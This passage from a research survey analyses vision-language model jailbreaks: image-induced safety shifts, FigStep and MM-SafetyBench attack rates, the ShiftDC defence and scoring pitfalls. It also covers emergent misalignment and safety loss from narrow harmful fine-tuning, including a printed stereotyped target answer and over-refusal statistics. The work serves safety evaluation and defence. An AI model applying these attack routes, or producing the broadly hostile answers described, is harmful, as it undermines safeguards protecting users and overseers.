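In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) try to identify which part of the shift matters. They collected harmful and harmless requests with related images, and made a text-only version of each by replacing the image with a caption. Then they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal vectors, to tell the harmful requests from the harmless ones.

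In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, the probes were right about 90% of the time on text but only about 65% of the time on requests with images. Probes trained on text and tested on images classified about 95% of harmless requests as safe, but also about 70% of harmful ones. Zou and colleagues concluded that an image makes the model represent a request as safer than it is.

To measure this, they defined a safety direction $s$, the average vector for harmless text minus the average for harmful text. They then compared it with the shift $m$ that comes from using an image instead of a caption. For attacks that succeeded, $m$ and $s$ had a cosine similarity above 0.7, and for attacks that failed it was below 0.2. Blank images also pushed the vectors towards the safe side. Their correction, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that lies along $s$:

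$$\hat h = h_{\text{image}} - \frac{m \cdot s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\, s, \qquad m = h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{caption}}$$

The correction leaves the rest of the shift in place, including what the model needs to describe the picture. On FigStep, where the request is written inside the image, it cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 62.4% to 8.5%. On MM-SafetyBench, a test set covering 13 kinds of harm, it cut the rate from 69.3% to 39.7% when the images contained key words from the request. Scores on general visual tests barely changed. The method is slower than running the model normally because the model has to write a caption first.

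Two of their results fit the theory badly. Pictures made by an image generator, with no writing in them, did not raise LLaVA's average rate on MM-SafetyBench, which was 45.4% with the pictures and 49.2% on text. With the pictures, the rate rose from 10.2% to 25.1% for illegal activity but fell from 59.6% to 18.8% for malware. ShiftDC also brought the rate about ten points below the text level, whereas a correction that only removed the image's distortion should bring it back to that level. The wording of the questions may explain both results. MM-SafetyBench moves the harmful part of a request into the picture and leaves a vaguer question in the text, so the text and image versions differ in wording as well as in the image.

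In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) make this objection against both Zou and colleagues and Guo and colleagues. If a question about fraud becomes a question about "this activity", the model may answer because of the new wording or because nobody could recognise fraud from the picture. Wei and colleagues therefore kept the text openly harmful. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and two other models, they found three distinct groups of internal vectors, one each for harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused and harmful requests it answered. Many of the harmful answers contained a warning about danger or illegality. They concluded that the model recognises the harm, but that the image moves it into a state in which it does not refuse.

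Their criticism does not quite fit Guo and colleagues, whose harmful instructions were in the text. But Wei and colleagues used the vector for the last token, as Zou and colleagues did, instead of an average over hundreds of image tokens. That would explain why harmful and harmless requests looked separate in one study of LLaVA and mixed in another. A probe can still pick up differences in subject matter, so near-perfect separation does not prove that the model represents harm as such. The warnings inside the harmful answers are more persuasive evidence because they appear in the model's output.

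### Separating the two effects

These studies leave open how much of the damage comes from training. For one set of questions, let $R$ be the attack success rate. The difference between a base language model on text and the finished vision-language model with images splits into two parts:

$$R_{\text{tuned, image}} - R_{\text{base, text}} = \underbrace{(R_{\text{tuned, text}} - R_{\text{base, text}})}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{tuned, image}} - R_{\text{tuned, text}})}_{\text{image}}$$

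Comparing attack success rates can separate the effect of training from the effect of the image only if all the rates come from the same questions. Lee, Kim and colleagues reported that their visually trained Llama-2 had an attack success rate of 54.4% on text and 96.2% with images. This 42-point gap may not be due to the images, because the questions also differed. The text questions came from SorryBench and WildJailbreak, and the ones with images came from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and SIUO. The model's rates on the two text sets alone differed by 32 points, so a difference between question sets can easily be as large as the gap between text and images.

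Pantazopoulos and colleagues used the same questions throughout, but they measured only the total effect. They used a blank image to imitate text-only use, but the VLSafe results show that it is a poor substitute for no image.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested models on 750 instructions, with and without images, so their results allow the full calculation. The table uses their percentages of harmful answers.

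| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MiniGPT-v2 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base language model, text | 28.93 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Vision-language model, text | 26.13 | 8.67 | 2.80 |
| Vision-language model, harmful image | 68.13 | 43.87 | 23.47 |
| Change with training | −2.80 | +8.54 | +2.67 |
| Change with image | +42.00 | +35.20 | +20.67 |

In all three models, the image accounts for most of the rise. A blank image alone adds 28 of LLaVA's 42 points, and Wei and colleagues report almost the same figure, 28.13, for the same model and dataset. MiniGPT-4 is the best evidence for Guo and colleagues' view. Visual training did not change its language model's weights, so forgetting cannot explain why its rate rose by more than 20 points when it was shown harmful images.

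Guo and colleagues go too far when they rule out fine-tuning as a cause. Zong and colleagues found more compliance after visual training even with no image in the prompt, and Lee, Kim and colleagues found a much larger rise on text with Llama-2. The image in the prompt also has an effect, because forgetting cannot explain why a model refuses a question on its own but answers it, with the same weights, when a white square is added. Training and the image both increase compliance, and the two groups of researchers were mostly measuring different parts of the total increase.

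Lee, Kim and colleagues also found that a remedy can work on one part and have little effect on the other. When they mixed VLGuard's safety examples into the visual training, the average rate on the image tests fell from 96.2% to 3.1%, but the rate on text fell only from 54.4% to 44.8%. The comparison is sound because each drop is measured on a single set of questions.

The image effect is still partly a result of training. The base models had learned to refuse requests made in text, and ordinary visual training then taught them to answer questions about images without teaching them to refuse any. One can call this a weakness to images or a gap in the training data.

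### Newer models do not all react the same way

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 and early 2024. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeated the blank-image test on a wider range of models, with 100 prompts per test and identical text in both conditions. A white image raised the attack success rate by 39 percentage points on LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 48% to 81% on Pixtral-12B, an open model from 2024. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, it lowered the rate from 18% to zero. The rate also fell slightly on two of the three other commercial models they tested and hardly changed on the third, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

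The added caution also affected harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of harmless questions on sensitive subjects without the image and 63% with it. The blank image increased such refusals by 8 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, 1 in Qwen2.5-VL and 28 in Qwen3-VL. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the models are judging risk sensibly. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size, though the colour has nothing to do with the request.

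*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models on 472 harmful requests with several kinds of image. Five of them refused more than 90% of the requests in every condition. The table shows refusal rates (higher is better) for five models chosen to show the range.

| Model | No image | Blank image | Harmless photograph | Harmful image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
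| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.5 | 99.8 | 98.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 71.8 | 77.3 | 67.8 |

Safety training that includes images is a likely reason for the improvement, though neither study had access to the developers' training data to confirm this. The older weakness remains. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) tested Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA models on MM-SafetyBench and moved the whole request, unchanged, from the text into an image. The attack success rate was on average 11.6 points higher than with text alone.

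### Consequences for harmful fine-tuning

Harmful training data and an image in the prompt are separate causes of damage, and their effects may combine, whether or not anyone intends harm. A model that refuses fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning may refuse even fewer when a user attaches an image. Testing it on text alone could therefore underestimate the damage. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found considerably more damage in tests with images than in text-only tests of the same model.

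The effects of fine-tuning and of the image need not add up exactly. If fine-tuning has raised the attack success rate on text to 90%, an image can add at most 10 points. Both may also affect the same parts of the model. Li, Zhang and colleagues searched their ten models for neurons that cause refusals. They found between 48 and 130 per model that respond to harmful text, less than 0.01% of the total. When they replaced the activity of those neurons with its average on safe questions, refusals fell substantially, including for requests with images. They found at most nine such neurons per model that respond to harmful images, and switching those off had no consistent effect. Fine-tuning that disables the neurons for text would therefore probably also weaken refusals of requests with images.

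This also limits what CMRM and ShiftDC can do. Both move the model's internal state for a prompt with an image closer to its state for text alone. That helps if the model still refuses harmful text. After harmful fine-tuning it may not, which would leave little safe behaviour for either method to restore.

Harmful fine-tuning starts with a model that can already take images, so researchers can measure how the effects of the training and the image interact. They can ask the model the same questions before and after fine-tuning, each time with and without an image. If the image raises the rate of harmful answers by 10 percentage points before fine-tuning and by 30 after it, the training has made the model more vulnerable to images, in addition to any loss of refusals on text alone. Nobody can make this comparison for visual instruction tuning, because the base language model cannot take an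 image before training.

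## Why do studies report different rates for the same model?

Two research groups can test the same model on the same dataset and report attack success rates 25 or even 40 percentage points apart. They may have prompted the model differently or scored its answers differently, and their papers often leave out the details that would show which.

Zong and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both tested LLaVA-1.5 on FigStep and VLGuard, but they disagree about whether training or the image makes models stop refusing harmful requests. FigStep has 500 requests, and VLGuard's test set has 442 harmful images and 558 harmless ones. The table gives attack success rates, which for VLGuard's harmless images cover only the harmful instructions.

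| Model | Test | Zong and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep | 90.40 | 65.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLGuard, harmful images | 72.62 | 90.05 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VLGuard, harmless images | 87.46 | 87.46 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | FigStep | 92.90 | 53.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLGuard, harmful images | 55.88 | 87.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | VLGuard, harmless images | 80.65 | 77.42 |

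For the smaller model, both groups counted 488 successes out of 558 on VLGuard's harmless images. On the harmful images, Guo and colleagues counted 398 successes and Zong and colleagues 321. On FigStep, Guo and colleagues counted fewer, 328 against 452. A misprint is unlikely, at least for VLGuard, because Guo and colleagues also report an overall rate of 88.60%, which matches their total of 886 successes in 1,000. The exact match on harmless images may be partly luck, since the two groups' counts for the larger model differ by 18 on those images.

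Studies even disagree about which of the two models does better on FigStep. The larger model did slightly worse than the smaller one in Zong and colleagues' tests, but clearly better in Guo and colleagues' tests. Guo and colleagues also report a third FigStep rate for the larger model, 70.47%, which they copied from the evaluation of a defence called AdaShield.

### Looking for the cause

Different lists of refusal phrases probably don't explain the gap between Zong and colleagues' rates and Guo and colleagues' rates. Zong and colleagues keep their list in their public code, according to the project description reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *VLGuard* (2024). Guo and colleagues call that list the standard one, so they probably used it or something close to it. A shorter list would also miss more refusals and raise every rate, but neither study's rates are higher on both tests. Zong and colleagues'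 high FigStep rate isn't just a product of the phrase list either. When they scored the answers again with the classifier Llama Guard, the smaller model's rate was 88.80%, close to the original 90.40%.

Decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token, are another possible explanation. Zong and colleagues always took the most probable token and cut answers off after 256 tokens. Guo and colleagues give no settings. If they sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the rate on 500 requests would typically vary by about two points between runs, far too little to explain a 25-point gap. A higher length limit could matter more, because a long harmful answer may end with a warning that contains a refusal phrase. That could lower the FigStep rate, but it would not explain the higher rate on VLGuard.

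The prompts may also have differed. Zong and colleagues sent FigStep's images with neutral text, whereas Guo and colleagues classify FigStep as a dataset in which both the image and the text are harmful. If their text repeated the harmful request, LLaVA could have recognised it from either the text or the image, which would fit their lower rate. They also gave FigStep's text without the images to four text-only language models, which refused between 63% and 74% of it. Those rates are surprising if the text was neutral, although replies such as "I cannot see the image" might have counted as refusals. However, elsewhere in the paper they describe FigStep in the usual way, with the harmful request in the image. The published details are not enough to determine the cause of the FigStep gap, and the cause of the VLGuard gap is even less clear.

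### Three ways to score an answer

Researchers use three main methods to decide whether an attack succeeded. One is keyword matching, which Zong and colleagues used to search answers for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". It takes little compute and anyone can repeat it exactly, but it ignores the rest of the answer.

A safety classifier such as Llama Guard labels answers according to a fixed set of harm categories. Guo and colleagues point out that some questions in MM-SafetyBench fall outside those categories, so Llama Guard could label an answer safe even though the model was meant to refuse the question. Similarly, for VLGuard, Zong and colleagues count any answer to a question about a harmful image as a failure, even if a classifier would label the text safe.

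The third method uses a general-purpose language model as a judge. Researchers give it the request, the answer and written instructions, and it returns a yes-or-no verdict or a score. If it returns a score, the rate also depends on the cut-off for counting an answer as harmful. For example, Qi and colleagues' headline rates included only answers that GPT-4 graded 5 out of 5. Including the 4s could have raised those rates but not lowered them.

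Suppose a user shows a model a handwritten note asking how to cheat in a spelling test. The table gives two invented answers and the verdict each method would probably reach if the researchers told the judge to check whether the answer helps with cheating.

| Answer | Keyword matching | Safety classifier | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry you're nervous. Write the hardest words on your eraser." | Refusal | Safe | Attack succeeded |
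| "Practise five words a night instead, and you won't need to cheat." | Attack succeeded | Safe | Refusal |

The first answer helps with the cheating but contains "I'm sorry", so keyword matching counts it as a refusal. The second refuses without a stock phrase, so keyword matching counts it as a successful attack. The judge labels both answers the opposite way, yet both methods report an attack success rate of 50%, so equal rates don't show that two methods agree. The classifier flags neither answer because spelling tests are not among its harm categories.

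The scoring method can affect one model's rate much more than another's. In Zong and colleagues' tests on FigStep, replacing keyword matching with Llama Guard lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate by 1.6 points and MiniGPT-v2's by about 15 points, from 93.60% to 78.52%.

### Agreement beyond chance

To find out whether two methods agree on individual answers, Guo and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters:

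$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose keyword matching and a judge each count 90 of 100 answers as harmful. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would both say "harmful" about $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of the time and both say "harmless" about $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$ of the time, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e = 0.82$. If they agree on 82 answers, kappa is therefore 0, even though they agree 82% of the time.

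Almost the same raw agreement can give a much better kappa. To check how well GPT-4 judges harmfulness, Zong and colleagues compared its verdicts on 100 samples with those of one of the researchers, who had not seen GPT-4's. GPT-4 had called 50 of the samples unsafe, the researcher called 53 unsafe, and they agreed on 81. Chance agreement is then

$$p_e = 0.50 \times 0.53 + 0.50 \times 0.47 = 0.50$$

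and kappa is $(0.81 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.62$. The totals of 50 and 53 look almost identical, but the two raters still disagreed about 19 samples. GPT-4 passed 11 that the researcher considered unsafe and flagged 8 that the researcher considered safe.

Guo and colleagues found that keyword matching and a language model judge often agree no better than chance. They warn that conclusions about an attack or a defence can therefore be misleading. Zong and colleagues' check is compatible with this finding because it compared GPT-4 with a person rather than with keyword matching.

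Kappa can be low even when two methods agree on most answers, though. The models that Guo and colleagues tested complied with about 70% to 89% of VLGuard's harmful requests. When most answers get the same label, chance agreement is high, so a few disagreements can bring kappa close to zero. In the example with 82% agreement, both methods report a rate of 90%, but they agree on which answers are refusals no more than chance would predict. A low kappa matters more for studying individual answers, or using the verdicts to filter training data, than for estimating a rough total.

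### An apology after the answer

Guo and colleagues also showed that keyword matching can easily give wrong results. When they told three vision-language models to add an apology after answering, the attack success rate of all three on FigStep fell to nearly zero.

They then gave the same instruction with MM-Vet, a general test of harmless questions about images. Keyword matching found no refusals without the instruction but counted nearly every answer as a refusal with it, even though the models' accuracy fell only slightly or modestly. InternVL2, the strongest of the three at following instructions, was counted as refusing every question but still got almost as many right as before. The instruction may also have caused some real refusals on FigStep, but keyword matching cannot distinguish those from harmful answers that end with an apology.

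Keyword matching can also count refusals as successful attacks. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues gave VLGuard's harmful instructions to Qwen2.5-14B, a text-only model, first on their own and then with captions describing the images. For the harmless images, adding captions raised the attack success rate from 11.1% to 79.9%. The researchers read the responses and found that Qwen2.5 often refused without using any of the standard phrases, so some of the increase came from a change in how it worded its refusals.

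Fine-tuning can change how a model phrases its refusals as well as how often it refuses. A model fine-tuned on short, informal answers might stop apologising but still refuse harmful requests. Keyword matching that looks for apologies would record this as a loss of safety.

### When the text gives the picture away

A test can also mislead if a model can pass it without using the image. The question "Where could I warm my hands?" doesn't mention a fire, so a model needs the photograph of the burning shed to recognize the danger. If the question is instead "How close can I get to this burning shed to warm my hands?", the text reveals the danger, and a model can answer safely without using the photograph.

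VLSafe's questions are harmful even without the photographs. When Guo and colleagues gave text-only models just the questions, the attack success rate was 0.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, 6.2% for Llama-3.1-70B and 13.2% for Mistral-7B. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which also received the photographs, had a rate of 58.28%. A low attack success rate on VLSafe would show that a vision-language model can still refuse harmful text when an image is present, but not that it can recognise danger in a picture.

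The text reveals less in MM-SafetyBench. On its questions about images of written key words, Llama-3.1-8B had a rate of 77.7% without the images. With captions, the rate fell to 38.3%, presumably because the captions included those words.

VLSBench is a test set designed to remove such leaks. Its questions do not reveal the danger in the image, so a model has to combine the question and the image to recognise it. Researchers built it after finding that safety training on text alone could raise models' rate of safe responses above 95% on several popular image-text tests, about as high as training that included images. On those tests, a high score after text-only training is weak evidence that the model has learned to judge images.

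The same problem affects measurements of damage. If harmful fine-tuning raises a model's rate on VLSafe, the model has become more willing to comply with harmful text when an image is present. VLSafe cannot measure whether the model has also become worse at noticing danger in the image itself.

### Before comparing two rates

The safest comparison is between two rates from the same study, measured with the same questions, settings and scoring method. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on FigStep before fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues report a rate of 65.6%, while Zong and colleagues report 90.40%. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model and gets 90% using Zong and colleagues' set-up. Compared with Guo and colleagues' figure, the rate would appear to have risen by 24 points, even though fine-tuning may have changed nothing.

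When comparing rates from different studies, a reader should first check that the models received the same text and images, including any system prompt. Studies that name the same dataset may not use the same examples. Guo and colleagues list VLSafe as having 3,000 examples, while Liu, Shang and colleagues used 1,110 questions from it. The reader should then compare the scoring methods, including the exact phrase list, classifier version or judge instructions, and the cut-off if the judge gives scores. Decoding settings and length limits matter less for a gap as large as the one on FigStep, but they could account for a few percentage points.

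The refusal rate on harmless questions is also useful, because a model that refuses everything, or apologises after every answer, can have an attack success rate near zero. If the researchers have published the model's answers, scoring a sample by hand is often more informative than comparing the two papers' descriptions of their methods.

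## What happens when a model is deliberately trained on harmful image-text pairs?

Two researchers trained a small open model on about 1,500 racist answers to questions about faces. The model then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions about unrelated photographs and, to a lesser degree, to questions with no image. This is the most detailed published experiment on deliberate harmful fine-tuning with images. It shows that a narrow set of harmful image-text pairs can do broad damage. It is much weaker evidence that the images made the damage worse, because no model was trained on the same material without the images.

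### Emergent misalignment

The models that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned became more willing to comply with harmful requests in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers even to questions unrelated to programming. On one set of open-ended questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned on average. Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

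Attack success rates don't measure emergent misalignment, which researchers test for by asking a model harmless questions and checking whether it gives harmful answers. A model could pass such a test, for example by describing a zebra politely and accurately, and still help anyone who asked it for something dangerous.

Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment with text in several model families, including some models with fewer than a billion parameters, although Gemma models resisted it more than Qwen and Llama models did. Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced it while alternately training models on misaligned and aligned data. Both the damage and the recovery depended heavily on superficial features of the data, and most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled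 for answer length.

### Training on faces

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), Gulati and Raval looked for the same effect in Gemma 3 4B, a vision-language model. Their dataset, Faces, has about 1,800 image-text pairs. The photographs come from UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 faces labelled by age, gender and ethnicity. Two large models wrote the questions and answers, which the researchers matched to faces using the labels.

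One example pairs a photograph of a girl who seems to be in school uniform with the question of whether she would make a good AI assistant, since she looks so obedient. The harmful answer is yes, based on a stereotype about East Asian girls. The dataset also contains a safe answer, which is that nobody can read a person's character from their appearance.

The photographs in Faces are ordinary portraits. The harm is in the loaded questions and especially the target answers, so a reviewer who read only the text would notice most of it, at least in the examples printed in the paper. Faces therefore doesn't test the harder case in which an image and a question each look harmless alone but are harmful together.

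Gulati and Raval trained on 1,500 examples, in a single pass and in batches of four, which makes 375 updates. They added LoRA matrices to the linear layers of both the vision encoder and the language model, with ranks from 8 to 256. They then tested the results on two sets of questions unrelated to racial stereotypes:

- 150 text-only questions on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, written by Claude Opus 4.5
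- 250 questions about everyday photographs, taken from LLaVA's instruction data

The model answered each question three times. Another vision-language model, GLM-4.6V, scored each answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100. The researchers kept the worst of the three scores for each question and averaged these over the test set. The table gives the results on questions with images.

| Version of Gemma 3 4B | Misalignment score |
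|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1.37 ± 0.33 |
| Rank 8, all examples harmful | 39.12 ± 1.51 |
| Rank 128, all examples harmful | 70.71 ± 1.22 |
| Rank 256, all examples harmful | 71.38 ± 1.14 |
| 10% of examples harmful | 39.12 ± 1.51 |
| Rank 128, then retrained on harmless data | 40.79 ± 1.69 |
| Rank 128, with the best steering | 50.36 ± 2.18 |

The model scored much lower on text-only questions. At rank 128 it scored 41.19, about 30 points less than with images. At rank 8 it scored 1.19, close to the score of an untuned model.

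Misalignment rose with LoRA rank and levelled off between ranks 128 and 256. Gulati and Raval attribute the rise to the number of trainable weights, since a larger adapter can learn more of the harmful behaviour. But the rank probably also affected how far the weights moved. The researchers used the same learning rate throughout and set LoRA's scaling so that the product $BA$ was added at full strength at every rank. At rank $r$, that product is a sum of $r$ rank-one matrices that all train at once, so a rank-128 adapter can change the model more in 375 updates than a rank-8 adapter can. Longer training or a higher learning rate might have produced the same damage at rank 8.

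### What a score of 70 means

A score of 70.71 is an average grade, not the percentage of answers that were harmful. The judge is instructed to give 40 to 49 for moderate misalignment and 70 to 79 for clearly harmful output. It is also instructed to choose the higher range when it is unsure and to treat an ambiguous answer as harmful.

Keeping the worst of three answers raises the average further. Suppose a model gives an answer that scores 80 one time in five, and otherwise gives answers that score zero. Its average over all answers is 16. The chance that at least one of three answers is harmful is

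$$1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

so the average of the worst scores is $0.488 \times 80 \approx 39$. A score of 39 could therefore come from a model that behaves well four times out of five.

Gulati and Raval used the worst of three answers because one answer may not show how badly a model can behave. For rank 128 with images, their appendix also gives a plain average of 55.23 over all three answers, about 15 points below the headline figure. They report that the other trends, including the gap between images and text, are the same with either method. Taking the worst answer therefore didn't create the effect, but it did make the effect look larger than it would to a user who asks each question once.

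The judge's instructions also define misalignment broadly, listing misrepresentation of an image as a possible sign. In one printed example, the fine-tuned model described a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the picture, and the judge scored the answer 95. Other printed answers are plainly hostile or full of stereotypes, so mistakes about the pictures can't explain all of the damage. But such mistakes can raise the score only on image questions, because text-only questions have no picture to misrepresent. A separate test of how accurately the fine-tuned model still described photographs would have shown how much these mistakes contributed.

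### Did the images make it worse?

Gulati and Raval conclude that images elicit misaligned behaviour more readily than text does, and that text-only tests may substantially underestimate the damage from fine-tuning. The model scored close to zero on the image questions before fine-tuning, so the questions alone did not elicit misaligned answers. If the ± figures are standard errors across questions, the gap of about 30 points at rank 128 is also too large to be due to chance in the selection of questions for each set.

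Still, the two sets of questions differ in how open-ended they are. A question about people in a street photograph leaves more room for a nasty remark than a question with one correct answer does. The image questions are also more like the training data, in which every example was a photograph followed by a question. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* reports that misalignment appears more readily in language models when the training and test prompts have a similar structure, and when the prompts leave more room for coherent harmful answers. The image questions fit both conditions better, which could produce a gap even if the model had no special weakness to images.

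The placement of the LoRA matrices is another possible cause of the gap between text-only questions and questions with images. Training changed both the vision encoder and the language model, but text-only questions pass through only the language model, so the changes to the encoder can affect only the answers to questions with images. Repeating the training with LoRA in the language model alone would show how much of the gap comes from the encoder.

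The most important missing comparison is with a model trained on the same questions and answers, but with the photographs removed or replaced by written descriptions. The 1,500 racist answers might have done as much damage in plain text. Testing both models on the same questions, with and without an image, would separate the effect of images in the training data from the effect of images in the prompt.

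*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* includes a control of this kind, though with harmless training data. It compares two models fine-tuned on spoken questions and answers with fresh copies fine-tuned on transcripts of the same material. The table gives attack success rates on harmful spoken requests from AdvBench.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on recordings | After training on transcripts |
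|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 20.19 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 9.42 | 16.35 |

The recordings made Audio Flamingo 3 less safe, while the transcripts made it safer. Both made Qwen2.5-Omni less safe, and the transcripts had the larger effect. The paper attributes the difference to how each model converts sound into inputs for its language model. Since the same words can have opposite effects in two audio models, we can't assume that photographs made things worse for Gemma.

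A company that fine-tunes a model on photographs should test it on photographs whatever the cause of the gap, because it will presumably deploy the model on photographs too.

### The same number twice

Gulati and Raval also varied the share of harmful examples in the training data, using 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with harmless examples making up the rest. They report a score of 39.12 at 10% and 70.71 at 100%, and show the values in between only in a graph.

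If the damage grew in proportion to the harmful ratio, the score at 10% would be

$$1.37 + 0.1 \times (70.71 - 1.37) \approx 8.3$$

The reported score is almost five times as high. With 1,500 training examples, that would mean about 150 harmful ones did more than half as much damage as 1,500. The researchers conclude that even a little harmful data can substantially compromise a model.

But 39.12 ± 1.51 is also the reported score for the rank-8 model trained entirely on harmful data. These should be two different models, because the paper says that everything outside the comparison of ranks used rank 128. Two models might have the same average by coincidence, but they are very unlikely to also have the same margin of error, to two decimal places, on 250 questions. One of the two figures is probably a copying mistake, and the appendix doesn't show which one.

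If the doubtful figure belongs to the rank-8 model, no reliable number supports the claim of a 29-fold rise from 10% harmful data. If it belongs to the 10% mixture, the image score at rank 8 is unknown, and so is the size of the paper's most striking gap (39.12 with images against 1.19 without). The comparison at rank 128 with fully harmful data doesn't depend on this figure, so it is safer to cite.

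The paper also has smaller inconsistencies. It mentions seven models in the comparison of ranks but lists six ranks, and it names layers 20 and 32 as the targets for steering but gives results for layers 20 and 25. It appears to report only one training run for each setting. If so, the margins of error leave out how much the score might change if someone repeated the training with the examples in a different order.

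### Is the damage confined to a few directions?

Gulati and Raval next looked at the model's internal vectors. If fine-tuning had changed them along only a few directions, a developer might be able to watch those directions for signs of harmful behavior, or remove them without retraining the model.

They took the vector at the final token of each prompt, stacked the vectors from the fine-tuned model into a matrix $H_{\text{ft}}$, and applied singular value decomposition. This method finds a set of perpendicular directions and a number $\sigma_i$ for each that measures how much of the data lies along it. The share captured by the top $k$ directions is

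$$\rho(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i} \sigma_i^2}$$

Ten directions captured 60–70% of the total in the language model, and fewer than five captured most of it in the vision encoder. The researchers concluded that the misalignment occupies a small part of the space.

The analysis does not compare the fine-tuned model with the untuned one. Gulati and Raval define a matrix for the untuned model, $H_{\text{base}}$, but decompose only $H_{\text{ft}}$. Vectors inside a language model tend to be concentrated in a few directions whatever the model has learned, partly because they share a large average component, which the formula does not subtract. Ten directions might capture just as much of $H_{\text{base}}$. The paper also finds the same concentration at every LoRA rank, although the misalignment score varied widely with rank. This would be expected if the concentration had little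 to do with misalignment.

Decomposing the difference, $H_{\text{ft}} - H_{\text{base}}$, would fit the question better. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) compared language models before and after narrow fine-tuning in roughly this way. The changes on the training prompts overlapped moderately or strongly with those on unrelated test prompts. This is better evidence that narrow training pushes a model in a shared direction, but it comes from models trained on text.

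### Retraining and steering

For one of their two remedies, Gulati and Raval did use the untuned model. They averaged the change that fine-tuning had made to the vectors at layer $\ell$ over a set of prompts $\mathcal{P}$, and then subtracted this average while the model was running:

$$c_\ell = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{P}} \left( h_\ell^{\text{ft}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{base}}(x) \right), \qquad \tilde h_\ell(x) = h_\ell^{\text{ft}}(x) - \alpha\, c_\ell$$

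This is called steering, and $\alpha$ sets its strength. At layer 20, a strength of 1.1 lowered the rank-128 model's score from 70.71 to 55.34, and 1.7 lowered it to 50.36. Steering the other way, with $\alpha = -0.5$, raised the score to 79.17. The direction is clearly related to misalignment, since moving along it changes the score both ways.

The steering results also suggest that this one direction accounts for only part of the damage. At $\alpha = 1$, the subtraction returns the average vector at that layer to where it was before fine-tuning. At 1.1, slightly past that point, the score was still about 55, compared with 1.37 for the untuned model. Later layers keep their trained changes and may bring some of the damage back. At layer 25, raising $\alpha$ further, from 1.1 to 1.7, sent the score from 55.32 back up to 69.09, probably because the answers were becoming incoherent.

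The other remedy was further fine-tuning on safe data. Gulati and Raval assumed that a developer would know the model had become misaligned but not which data had caused it. They fine-tuned the rank-128 model on about 2,000 safe examples from an unrelated part of BeaverTails-V, an image-text safety dataset. This reduced the score by 42%, to 40.79, whereas the best steering reduced it by 29%. The model was still far more misaligned than before the harmful fine-tuning, even though it had now been trained on more safe examples than harmful ones.

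It is hard to say what the retraining changed. The examples came from a safety dataset, so some may have taught caution directly, in which case the result overstates what harmless data alone can do. The finding by Rao and colleagues about answer length suggests another possible explanation. If the new examples had shorter or blander answers than those in Faces, the model may have picked up that style, and a short answer contains less for a judge to object to. The paper doesn't compare answer lengths. In one printed example, the retrained model's description of a photograph was still judgemental and stereotyped, and scored 55.

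### Which models and media have researchers attacked?

Neither of the test sets used with Faces consists of harmful requests, so the experiment provides little evidence about refusals. In a separate study, *Stealth Fine-Tuning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a vision-language model that reasons step by step before it answers, on 499 examples of text that the model had written itself. Its attack success rate on the harmful requests in AdvBench, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 0% to 65.19%. Its scores on four general tests, two of them with images, improved or stayed about the same, so a check of its abilities would not have revealed the damage.

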